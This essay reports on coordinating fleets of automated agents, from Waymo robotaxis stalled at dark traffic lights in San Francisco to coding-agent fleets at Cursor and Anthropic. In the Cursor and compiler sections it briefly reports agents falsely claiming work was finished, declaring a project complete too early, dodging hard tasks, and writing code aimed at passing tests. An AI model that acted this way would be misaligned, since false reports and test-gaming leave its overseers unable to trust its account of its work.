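On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

By default, the cars treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, a common type of US junction where every driver stops and then they take turns. In some cases, a car also asked Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to go, and waited in the traffic lane until somebody answered. In the terms used for coding agents, this was asking and stopping.

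According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages. They also worked for the first few hours on 20 December. The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services.

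| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars have no notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
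| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo or first responders had to retrieve it.

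Those figures do not give a failure rate for dark junctions, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and a car that waited two minutes for an answer may then have crossed successfully. Some accounts also reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the 1,593 stops involved 829 cars, an average of about two each.

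The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. City officials think the true numbers were higher, because staff were too busy to record every incident. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move a car, but the city counted at least four.

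Emergency dispatchers trying to get cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes.

### Why the requests piled up

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain blamed the scale of the blackout and the system's cautious approach to fully dark junctions. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars encountered more dark lights as the evening went on, so more of them sent requests for help. Answers took longer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

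Waymo was also slow to take its cars off the road. Its practice was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress. The power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic.

Some robotaxis then blocked others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. To clear such a jam, staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

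### The arithmetic of asking

Suppose one person answers questions from a group of agents, one question at a time. The person's load is the share of each hour that the answers take up:

load = agents × requests per hour × minutes per answer ÷ 60

With 20 agents, 2 requests each per hour and 1.25 minutes per answer, the load is 0.83. The person is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, which sounds manageable. But questions arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. In the standard model, where both vary at random, the average time from asking to receiving an answer is

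minutes per answer ÷ (1 − load).

Here that is 7.5 minutes, six times as long as the answer itself takes.

| Agents | Load | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.1 min |
| 20 | 0.83 | 7.5 min |
| 22 | 0.92 | 15 min |
| 23 | 0.96 | 30 min |
| 40 | 1.67 | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 agents to 23 quadruples the wait, so a supervisor who has coped with a slowly growing group may get little warning before falling behind.

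With 40 agents, 80 questions arrive every hour and the person can answer 48, so the backlog grows by 32 questions an hour while that rate holds. If each agent stops until it gets its answer, it asks nothing else while it waits, so the queue eventually levels off. About 16 of the 40 agents are then waiting at any moment, each for about 20 minutes.

The formula also assumes that agents need help at unrelated times, but a failure that affects all of them makes them ask at once. If all 20 agents ask together, the first gets its answer after 1.25 minutes and the last after 25, with an average of 13. If the failure also raises each agent's requests from 2 an hour to 6, the load rises to 2.5, and a staffing level based on ordinary days is far too low. A user whose coding agents all lost access to a shared server and asked what to do would face the same surge of requests.

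Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, there would have been about 19 a minute. If each answer took 1.25 minutes, 70 staff could handle 56 requests a minute, enough even if every car had asked at every dark light. If each answer took five minutes, they could handle only 14.

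This calculation suggests that the total number of crossings was less of a problem than the surge around 5 pm and the time each answer took. It cannot establish how overloaded the staff were, because Waymo's accounts of the day do not include the number of requests or the time per answer. The same staff also had to help Waymo cars in other cities.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond before a backlog builds. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

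Marking a region lowers the number of requests per hour in the formula. If it halved them, one person could supervise 40 agents with the load that 20 produced before. One decision about the region replaces many decisions about junctions, most of which would have had the same answer. The drawback is that when a car misjudges a junction, the supervisor no longer checks its decision.

The change brings the cars closer to the aviation rule, since they can follow their default without a reply. However, the blackout notice is itself a coordination signal and has to reach the cars. If an earthquake also disabled mobile networks, a car might receive neither the notice nor an answer to its question. The robotaxi accounts do not describe what a car would do then, whereas the aviation rule is written for a loss of communication.

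### New rules and later incidents

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo declined to tell the Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled. Waymo claimed the data were confidential, but disclosed the figure in its filing three weeks later. It also argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address.

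San Francisco disagreed, and in February it asked the state to require robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans, test them with local agencies and expand them as their fleets grow. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had already called for proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

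California has since set limits on some of the delays. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds, and the vehicle regulator's new rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, include the same limit. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the cars must leave within two minutes. The regulator can restrict fleet size when public safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

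The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders. A company could meet it by hiring more hotline staff while its cars still waited in a long queue for remote assistance. A limit on fleet size caps the number of agents in the formula, so it could shorten waits for both the hotline and remote assistance.

Waymo cars have blocked traffic in San Francisco again for reasons that a blackout notice does not cover. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some ran out of charge in the street (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The mayor then wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, according to KQED. On 18 November, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay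 Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) reported that state regulators had barred the fleet from California's freeways the day before, after a series of safety incidents.

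## Coding fleets at Cursor and Anthropic

A company that runs hundreds of coding agents in one repository would soon have a queue like Waymo's if each agent asked a person about every unexpected edit. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have run large groups of agents for days with little human help.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own engineers. They usually changed several things at once without a controlled comparison, so their reports are better evidence of what went wrong than of which fix worked.

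### One lock for twenty agents

The engineer Wilson Lin started Cursor's experiment as a side project to see how well language models could build a web browser. Lin described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026, and in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases* a month later. A single agent lost track of the work and often said it had finished when it hadn't, so Lin switched to groups of agents.

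In the first group design, all agents had equal status and shared one file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. The file had a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

The agents often misused the lock. They held it too long, forgot to release it or tried to acquire it when they already had it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without holding the lock. More detailed instructions did not help.

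Expiry times would have freed locks held by failed agents, but locking slowed the group even when agents used it correctly. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three (one to three, according to the February article) because they spent most of their time waiting.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent holds the lock for h of those minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group finishes at most one task every h minutes, the same rate as 10/h agents that never have to wait.

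| Time each agent holds the lock per task | Upper limit on the group's output |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 120 agents' worth |
| 30 seconds | 20 agents' worth |
| 4 minutes | 2.5 agents' worth |

A program can add a line to a file in milliseconds, but an agent that takes the lock before reading the file and deciding what to do may hold it for minutes. A tool that took the lock, recorded the claim and released the lock in one step would avoid most of the waiting, because the model would not hold the lock while thinking.

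### Avoiding contested work

Lin next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it. This reduced the overhead, and a failed agent could no longer leave a lock behind.

The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for getting a whole feature to work, and the group stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

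This is a form of yielding, and if every agent yields, none of them does the contested job. It is harder to notice than a deadlock because all the agents stay active and keep making commits.

Part of the reason may be that large changes are more likely to collide with other agents' work. Suppose other agents change each file about once every 30 minutes, at random times. An agent that needs five minutes to change one file has an 85% chance of finishing before another agent changes it. An agent that needs an hour to change three files has about a 1 in 400 chance. Agents that try to avoid collisions will therefore tend to choose small jobs.

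Lin blamed the lack of a hierarchy. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published in July 2026, Lin suggested that a similar problem arose because models have learned from working with people in existing projects to leave core code alone, even when it needs to change. Both explanations are plausible, and Cursor did not test them separately.

### Planners and workers

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. In an early version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an executor handed out the tasks, but the group had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin then had the executor do the planning too, but it slept at random, stopped launching workers, did their work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many jobs at once.

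The final design had two main roles:

- **Planners** divide the work into tasks and write no code. A planner can pass part of its area to a subplanner, which can divide it further. The main planner does not know which agents take its tasks, or whether any agent has taken them.
- **Workers** each take one task and complete it in their own copy of the repository. They don't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the task.

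By default, a worker proceeds on a private copy without any signal from the others. The planner keeps workers apart by dividing the work between them. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that this is why most commits had no conflicts. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running, with roughly 300 on each machine.

One agent needed a JavaScript engine that others were still writing. It added an existing engine, QuickJS, as a temporary substitute, planning to remove it once theirs was ready. This let it continue without waiting for the others or interfering with their work. The agent had information about what the others were doing, so the agents were apparently not completely separated.

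Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' output. It had become another bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for a single agent.

### Why Cursor tolerated collisions

At first, Cursor required the code to be fully correct before every commit, so one typo or changed function could halt the whole system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way.

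Such a rule holds up more work in a larger fleet. Suppose one commit in 100 breaks the program and a repair takes five minutes. The table compares a fleet that stops committing during each repair with one that keeps committing. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that errors occur independently.

| Commits per hour if nobody stops | Commits per hour if everyone stops for repairs | Average number of unrepaired errors if nobody stops | Share of the time with no errors if nobody stops |
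|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 545 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 1,071 | 8 | 0.02% |

A small fleet loses little capacity by stopping, and its code is usually free of errors anyway. Stopping wastes most of a large fleet's capacity, but if the fleet keeps working, the code almost always contains errors.

Cursor chose to let its agents carry on despite small errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them, and sometimes let agents change the same file at once. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, and that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The average was much lower. Even if the agents had made all of the project's nearly 30,000 commits during the week-long run, they would have averaged about 180 an hour.

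In the cost rule for pricing.py, this assumes that C is small, because Git's history keeps any committed change that another agent overwrites. The agents also wrote in Rust, whose strict compiler catches many incompatible edits, though some still compile.

Nobody depended on the browser while the agents were building it. For software that people use, Lin suggests keeping a separate clean branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and fixes the remaining errors before release.

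### The quality of the browser

Two days after Cursor's first article, a programmer writing as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the attempt produced 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. One would expect this from a fleet that is almost never free of errors, though the errors may not have come from collisions.

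Cursor soon added build instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison got the browser running. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) found that Google's home page and a personal blog were legible and mostly correct, with obvious display errors. In a later demonstration, the browser loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly. JavaScript was off because one of the agents had disabled it while others worked on the engine.

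Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a system rated 4. It also gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5, because the parts depended heavily on each other. Software Improvement Group sells the analysis tool it used. Its ratings also can't show how much of the problem came from tolerated conflicts rather than weak models or vague instructions.

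Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code. An early version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and the agents used some outside code that they should have written themselves. Lin blamed both problems on the agents' instructions.

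The critic embedding-shapes then built a basic browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's browser. The projects differed in scope, and a person guided the single agent, so the comparison does not measure what the fleet added. It does show that a large number of agents, lines or commits is poor evidence of progress.

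### Claims on tasks in Anthropic's compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment with fewer agents and no planner. Sixteen agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

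Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it created a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a shared directory called current_tasks. When it finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its own, sent the result to the shared repository and removed the claim. The agents had no other way to communicate.

If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. Git normally handles such a case like this:

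1. Agents A and B each create the claim file in their own copy and commit it.
2. A sends its commit to the shared repository first, and Git accepts it.
3. B tries to send its own commit. Git rejects it, because the shared repository now has a commit that B's copy lacks.
4. B fetches A's commit, finds the claim and picks a different task.

Each file should name its owner. Otherwise, if A and B wrote the same text, Git would merge the two files without reporting a conflict, and B might think the claim was its own.

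Each agent in this system claimed only its own task, whereas Cursor's agents had all needed the same lock to claim any task. The claims did not cover files, so agents working on different tasks could still change the same code. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them.

Carlini does not mention an expiry time for claims, so a claim would presumably remain if the agent holding it stopped running. One agent did accidentally end its own session loop by running a command that killed every shell (the program that runs typed commands) in its container.

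### When claims help

Claims work well when there are many separate tasks. Early in the project, the compiler failed hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent worked on compiling a different small program.

The table shows estimates of how much claims add. When 16 agents each pick a task at random, some pick the same one. Claims prevent this by limiting each task to one agent.

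| Available tasks | Different tasks in progress without claims (average) | With claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 16 |

Carlini's agents usually took what they considered the "next most obvious" problem, and copies of one model are likely to find the same problem obvious. Claims can therefore prevent a lot of duplicated work even with 1,000 tasks available. If agents chose at random instead, claims would matter most when there were about as many tasks as agents.

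Claims don't create more tasks, however. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, they had one large job instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents didn't help. Respecting a claim on the job could have prevented the overwriting, but it would have left 15 agents with nothing to do.

Carlini solved this by splitting the job using GCC, a C compiler known to work. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

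For example, if Claude's share had 64 files and exactly one was faulty, testing half of the remaining files each time would find it in six tests. Different agents got different random shares, so they found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and these needed a further search for pairs.

Carlini used randomness in the ordinary tests too, letting an agent run a quick random sample of 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could notice when a change broke something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

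Unlike Cursor, Carlini made the rules for commits stricter over time. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that did this. This may have been practical because his fleet was smaller. It completed about six sessions an hour on average, so a check or repair held up far less work than it would have at Cursor.

The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a competent textbook design, but found signs that the agents had worked towards passing the tests and concluded that it would not generalise well beyond them. When agents take their tasks from a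 list of failing tests, problems that no test covers may never get onto the list.

### Sixty-four agents rewriting Bun

Reports on larger fleets had appeared by the second half of 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

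Each agent had its own files to translate, but this did not keep the agents apart. About two minutes into the first full run, they disrupted each other with these Git commands:

- "git stash" puts away the uncommitted changes in the working directory, including other agents' changes.
- "git stash pop" brings back the most recently stored changes, whichever agent stored them.
- "git reset --hard" throws away uncommitted changes.

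An agent may run one of these commands only to tidy up its own work, but the command affects everyone in the directory. Lin had seen a similar problem at Cursor, where many agents simultaneously ran "git restore", which can also discard changes.

Giving each agent a separate worktree would have filled the disk. Sumner instead banned every Git command except those that commit a specific file, and later divided the agents among four worktrees, 16 to each. Sumner also banned Cargo, Rust's build tool, at this stage because it was slow. According to Lin, Git and Cargo both use shared locks internally, so agents can block each other even in a system with no locks of its own.

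After the agents had translated all 1,448 files, they dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors. A script ran the compiler's check once, grouped the errors by file and gave them to the agents. The agents did not run the check themselves or use Git until they had finished.

This avoided most of the need for claims, because the files already divided the work. In its guide to such migrations, Anthropic recommends a script that hands out files and counts one as finished once its translation exists on disk. If a run stops, the script can work out the remaining tasks from the files, without relying on old status messages. Anthropic also recommends letting only one process rebuild the program, so that agents don't each start the same slow build.

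Bun's whole test suite passed before the merge, but nineteen regressions emerged afterwards. Anthropic says it has fixed them all. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the project depended on an engineer who knew the code well, a very strong test suite and a large budget. Sumner also monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Without that supervision, the agents might have kept running "git stash".

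### Cursor's second system

Cursor's July 2026 article gives reason to doubt that conflicts in a fleet will resolve without intervention. Lin compared the system from the browser project with a new one by having each build a version of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. Cursor tested the results with database queries that the agents did not know about.

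After four hours, the new system answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models. The old system's results ranged from 11% to 77%. The difference in behaviour was greatest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor stopped the old system before two hours had passed.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
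| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old system's conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor stopped it, so the error rate was no longer low and steady. Many of its commits probably undid or redid other agents' work. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves, but the July article says they are bad at it and usually either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

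This test is closer to a controlled comparison than the earlier accounts, but Cursor still designed and ran it on its own products. The new system also differed from the old one in many ways, so it is unclear which change mattered most. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old system eventually passed the whole test too, despite tolerating conflicts, but its database engine took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new system.

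In the new system, a separate agent resolves each merge conflict on behalf of both sides. It acts only when there is a conflict, whereas all work had to pass through the old integrator. For the workers, this is a form of escalation to another agent instead of a person.

Merging cannot settle design disagreements between planners. Planners now record their decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any documents that contradict each other. Workers can also report a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while an agent splits it, so that fewer workers need the same file.

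Cursor also changed its rules to keep agents from avoiding difficult work. An agent may now deliberately break other agents' code if it judges that a core part of the program needs to change. It makes a small, focused change and leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and updates its own part.

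## Separate copies of the code and the merge that follows

Cursor's workers each edited their own copy of the repository, which is now the usual arrangement for coding agents. According to tianpan.co, Cursor's editor runs up to eight agents in separate worktrees, Claude Code manages worktrees itself, and VS Code and JetBrains' editors support them too. Each agent works on its own copy and leaves any conflicts for the merge.

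### Two writers sharing one index

Git saves changes in two steps. The command "git add" puts a file's current contents into the index, and "git commit" then saves what is in the index. A working directory has only one index, so when two agents share the directory, a commit by either one includes whatever both have added by then.

*Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) measured how often this fault occurs. The fault depends on timing and may take thousands of attempts to appear, so the test used two simple scripts instead of agents. Each script repeatedly created a new file, added it and committed it under its own name.

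| | Shared directory, no pause | Shared directory, 200 ms pause | Shared directory, no pause, longer run | Separate worktrees, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to commit | 400 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 | 2,800 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 | 0 |
| Attempts where the other script had already committed the file | 18 | 67 | 120 | 0 |
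| Files that ended up in no commit | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the scripts paused for 200 milliseconds between adding and committing, every commit contained the other script's file. The likely sequence is as follows, with invented times.

| Time | What happens | New files in the index afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A adds a1 | a1 |
| 10 ms | B adds b1 | a1, b1 |
| 200 ms | A commits both files | none |
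| 205 ms | A adds a2 | a2 |
| 210 ms | B commits a2, thinking it is b1 | none |
| 215 ms | B adds b2 | b2 |
| 405 ms | A commits b2, thinking it is a2 | none |

From then on, the scripts keep committing each other's files. The totals fit this pattern. All 400 files were in 333 commits, and a commit could hold at most one new file from each script. So 67 commits must have held a file from each, and the other 266 held only the wrong script's file. Undoing one of A's commits later to remove A's work would probably remove B's instead.

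Git locks the index while a command is changing it and releases the lock when the command ends, so the index is unprotected between "git add" and "git commit".

Agents usually take longer than 200 milliseconds between adding and committing, because the model has to see the result of the first command before it produces the second. They also commit much less often than these scripts. Suppose each agent commits once every 20 minutes and takes 10 seconds between the two commands. When one agent commits, the chance that a particular other agent has a file waiting in the index is 10/1,200, or 0.8%. With seven other agents, the chance that at least one does is about 6%.

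Worktrees remove the problem because each has its own index. Emacs Redux (2026) explains that each also has its own record of the current branch, and that Git does not allow the same branch to be open in two worktrees. The worktrees share one store of saved commits, so creating another is nearly instant and mainly uses disk space for the extra working files.

### How often separate branches conflict

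When the agents finish, somebody has to merge their branches. On GitHub, this usually starts with a pull request, a proposal to merge a branch into the project's main code. Two studies replayed such merges and counted a conflict whenever Git could not combine the text automatically. This happens, for example, when both sides change the same lines or one edits a file that the other deletes.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started with 932,791 pull requests by coding agents and kept the 142,652 that nobody had merged. They could replay the merge for 107,026 of these, and 27.67% of those produced a conflict. The median conflict involved two files.

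| Agent | Pull requests replayed | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 20% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 23% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 26% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 32% |

The agents worked on different projects and tasks, so these rates don't show which are better at avoiding conflicts. Leaving out merged pull requests probably raises the overall rate, since those had no conflict or one that somebody resolved. The changes on the main branch could also have come from people, so this study doesn't measure conflicts between agents specifically.

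Larger changes conflicted more often. The rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines, nearly 30% at 25 lines, and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly. Small changes help mainly if the project can merge each one soon after the agent writes it. If an agent split its work into twelve two-line pull requests and left them all open, they would produce 1.2 conflicts on average at these rates, compared with 0.3 for one 25-line change.

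In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) compared agents' changes with each other, using 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so they predate current models. Of the pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's in the same repository. In nearly all of these overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as two from Codex.

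The researchers took one pair from each of 747 repositories and could test 716 of them. Pairs from the same product conflicted in 19.8% of cases (119 of 601), and pairs from different products in 41.7% (48 of 115). The difference may come from the projects, since only 122 repositories had pairs from different products.

About 42% of the conflicts, counted by file, involved more than overlapping edits. In 27%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15%, both had created the same file with different contents.

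With a conflict rate of 20% per pair of branches, the chance of at least one conflict rises quickly as branches are added, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of branches. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the pairs are independent.

| Branches to merge | Pairs | Average number of conflicting pairs | Chance of no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
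| 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 8 | 28 | 5.6 | 0.2% |

Agents with well-separated tasks can do much better, and some conflicts are easy to fix. The developer of Bernstein, a tool for coding agents, describes merging the work of ten parallel agents, where three of the merges conflicted. All three conflicts were in one file where each agent had registered a new command. The developer resolved each in less than two minutes by keeping both sides. Giving each command its own registration file would have avoided these conflicts.

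### Clean merges that break the program

Git compares lines of text, so it can combine two changes without a conflict and still produce a broken program. Suppose pricing.py defines a function called apply_discount.

1. Agent A renames the function to discounted_price and updates the five places that call it. All tests pass on A's branch.
2. Agent B, in another worktree, creates gift_cards.py, which calls apply_discount. The function still has its old name there, so all tests pass on B's branch too.
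3. Git merges the branches. A changed existing files and B added a new one, so no lines overlap and Git reports no conflict.
4. The merged program has no function called apply_discount. When a customer uses a gift card, the call fails.

B based its decision on a stale read of pricing.py. Git cannot detect this because it records which lines each agent changed but not which lines the agent relied on. B never edited pricing.py, so Git merges A's changes to that file without reporting a conflict with B's work.

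How easily somebody notices the fault depends on what A changed.

| A's change to apply_discount | Effect on B's code after the merge | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Renames it | The call fails | A compiler in languages such as Rust, or a test that runs B's code |
| Adds a required input | The call fails | The same |
| Expects cents instead of dollars | The program runs but treats 50 dollars as 50 cents | A test that checks the final amount |

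Xu and colleagues use the term "build conflict" for the first two when they stop the program from compiling, and "semantic conflict" for the third. Their 19.8% figure includes neither kind. Running the full tests on each branch separately doesn't catch these conflicts because the fault exists only in the combined code, so the tests have to run again after every merge.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a similar case with live agents. One agent replaced an invoice field called `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, in its own worktree, wrote code to add up invoices. The two changes merged cleanly, but the program worked only if the second agent had used the new field.

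| Model | Runs per condition | Successes without coordination | Successes with a vague warning | Successes with an exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The vague warning mentioned only that a teammate might be editing a certain file. The plan gave the second agent the new field and an instruction to write for that version, and it also set the order of the merges. Muku designed the scenario to produce this failure and also developed the planning tool, so the zeros don't indicate how often such failures occur in ordinary work. A stronger model would not have helped, because the new field's name was nowhere in the second agent's worktree.

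### Pairs of agents on related features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents can divide overlapping work, using 652 tasks created from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the agents start from the same code and each gets a description of a different feature. The two features are compatible but affect the same part of the program. Each agent works on its own virtual machine and can send messages to the other. The researchers then merge the two results and run the tests for both features.

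For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Overall, the pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than the single agents. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

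Dividing the work does not have to cause such a loss. In the version of the paper for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints. The best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

#### What messages changed

Messages made almost no difference to the final success rate. It averaged 17.6% across the five models without them and 17.1% with them, although agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on communication.

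Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts. Using Git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5's success rate rose from 14% to 20% when its agents could talk. When that merge failed, the researchers also tried keeping both sides' lines, and then had a small model resolve trivial conflicts. With these methods, GPT-5 reached 28% with or without messages. Messages therefore mostly prevented conflicts that these methods could resolve afterwards. In a project that relies on Git's ordinary merge, messages would help more than the final scores suggest.

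An early plan was particularly useful. Pairs that exchanged a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs.

The agents were better at agreeing on where to edit than on what the code should do. In one task, each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a program for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One of the options determined whether "CA" and "ca" should count as the same value. The first agent correctly set it to ignore capitalization by default, but the second listed the opposite default in a status message. Neither noticed, and the task failed.

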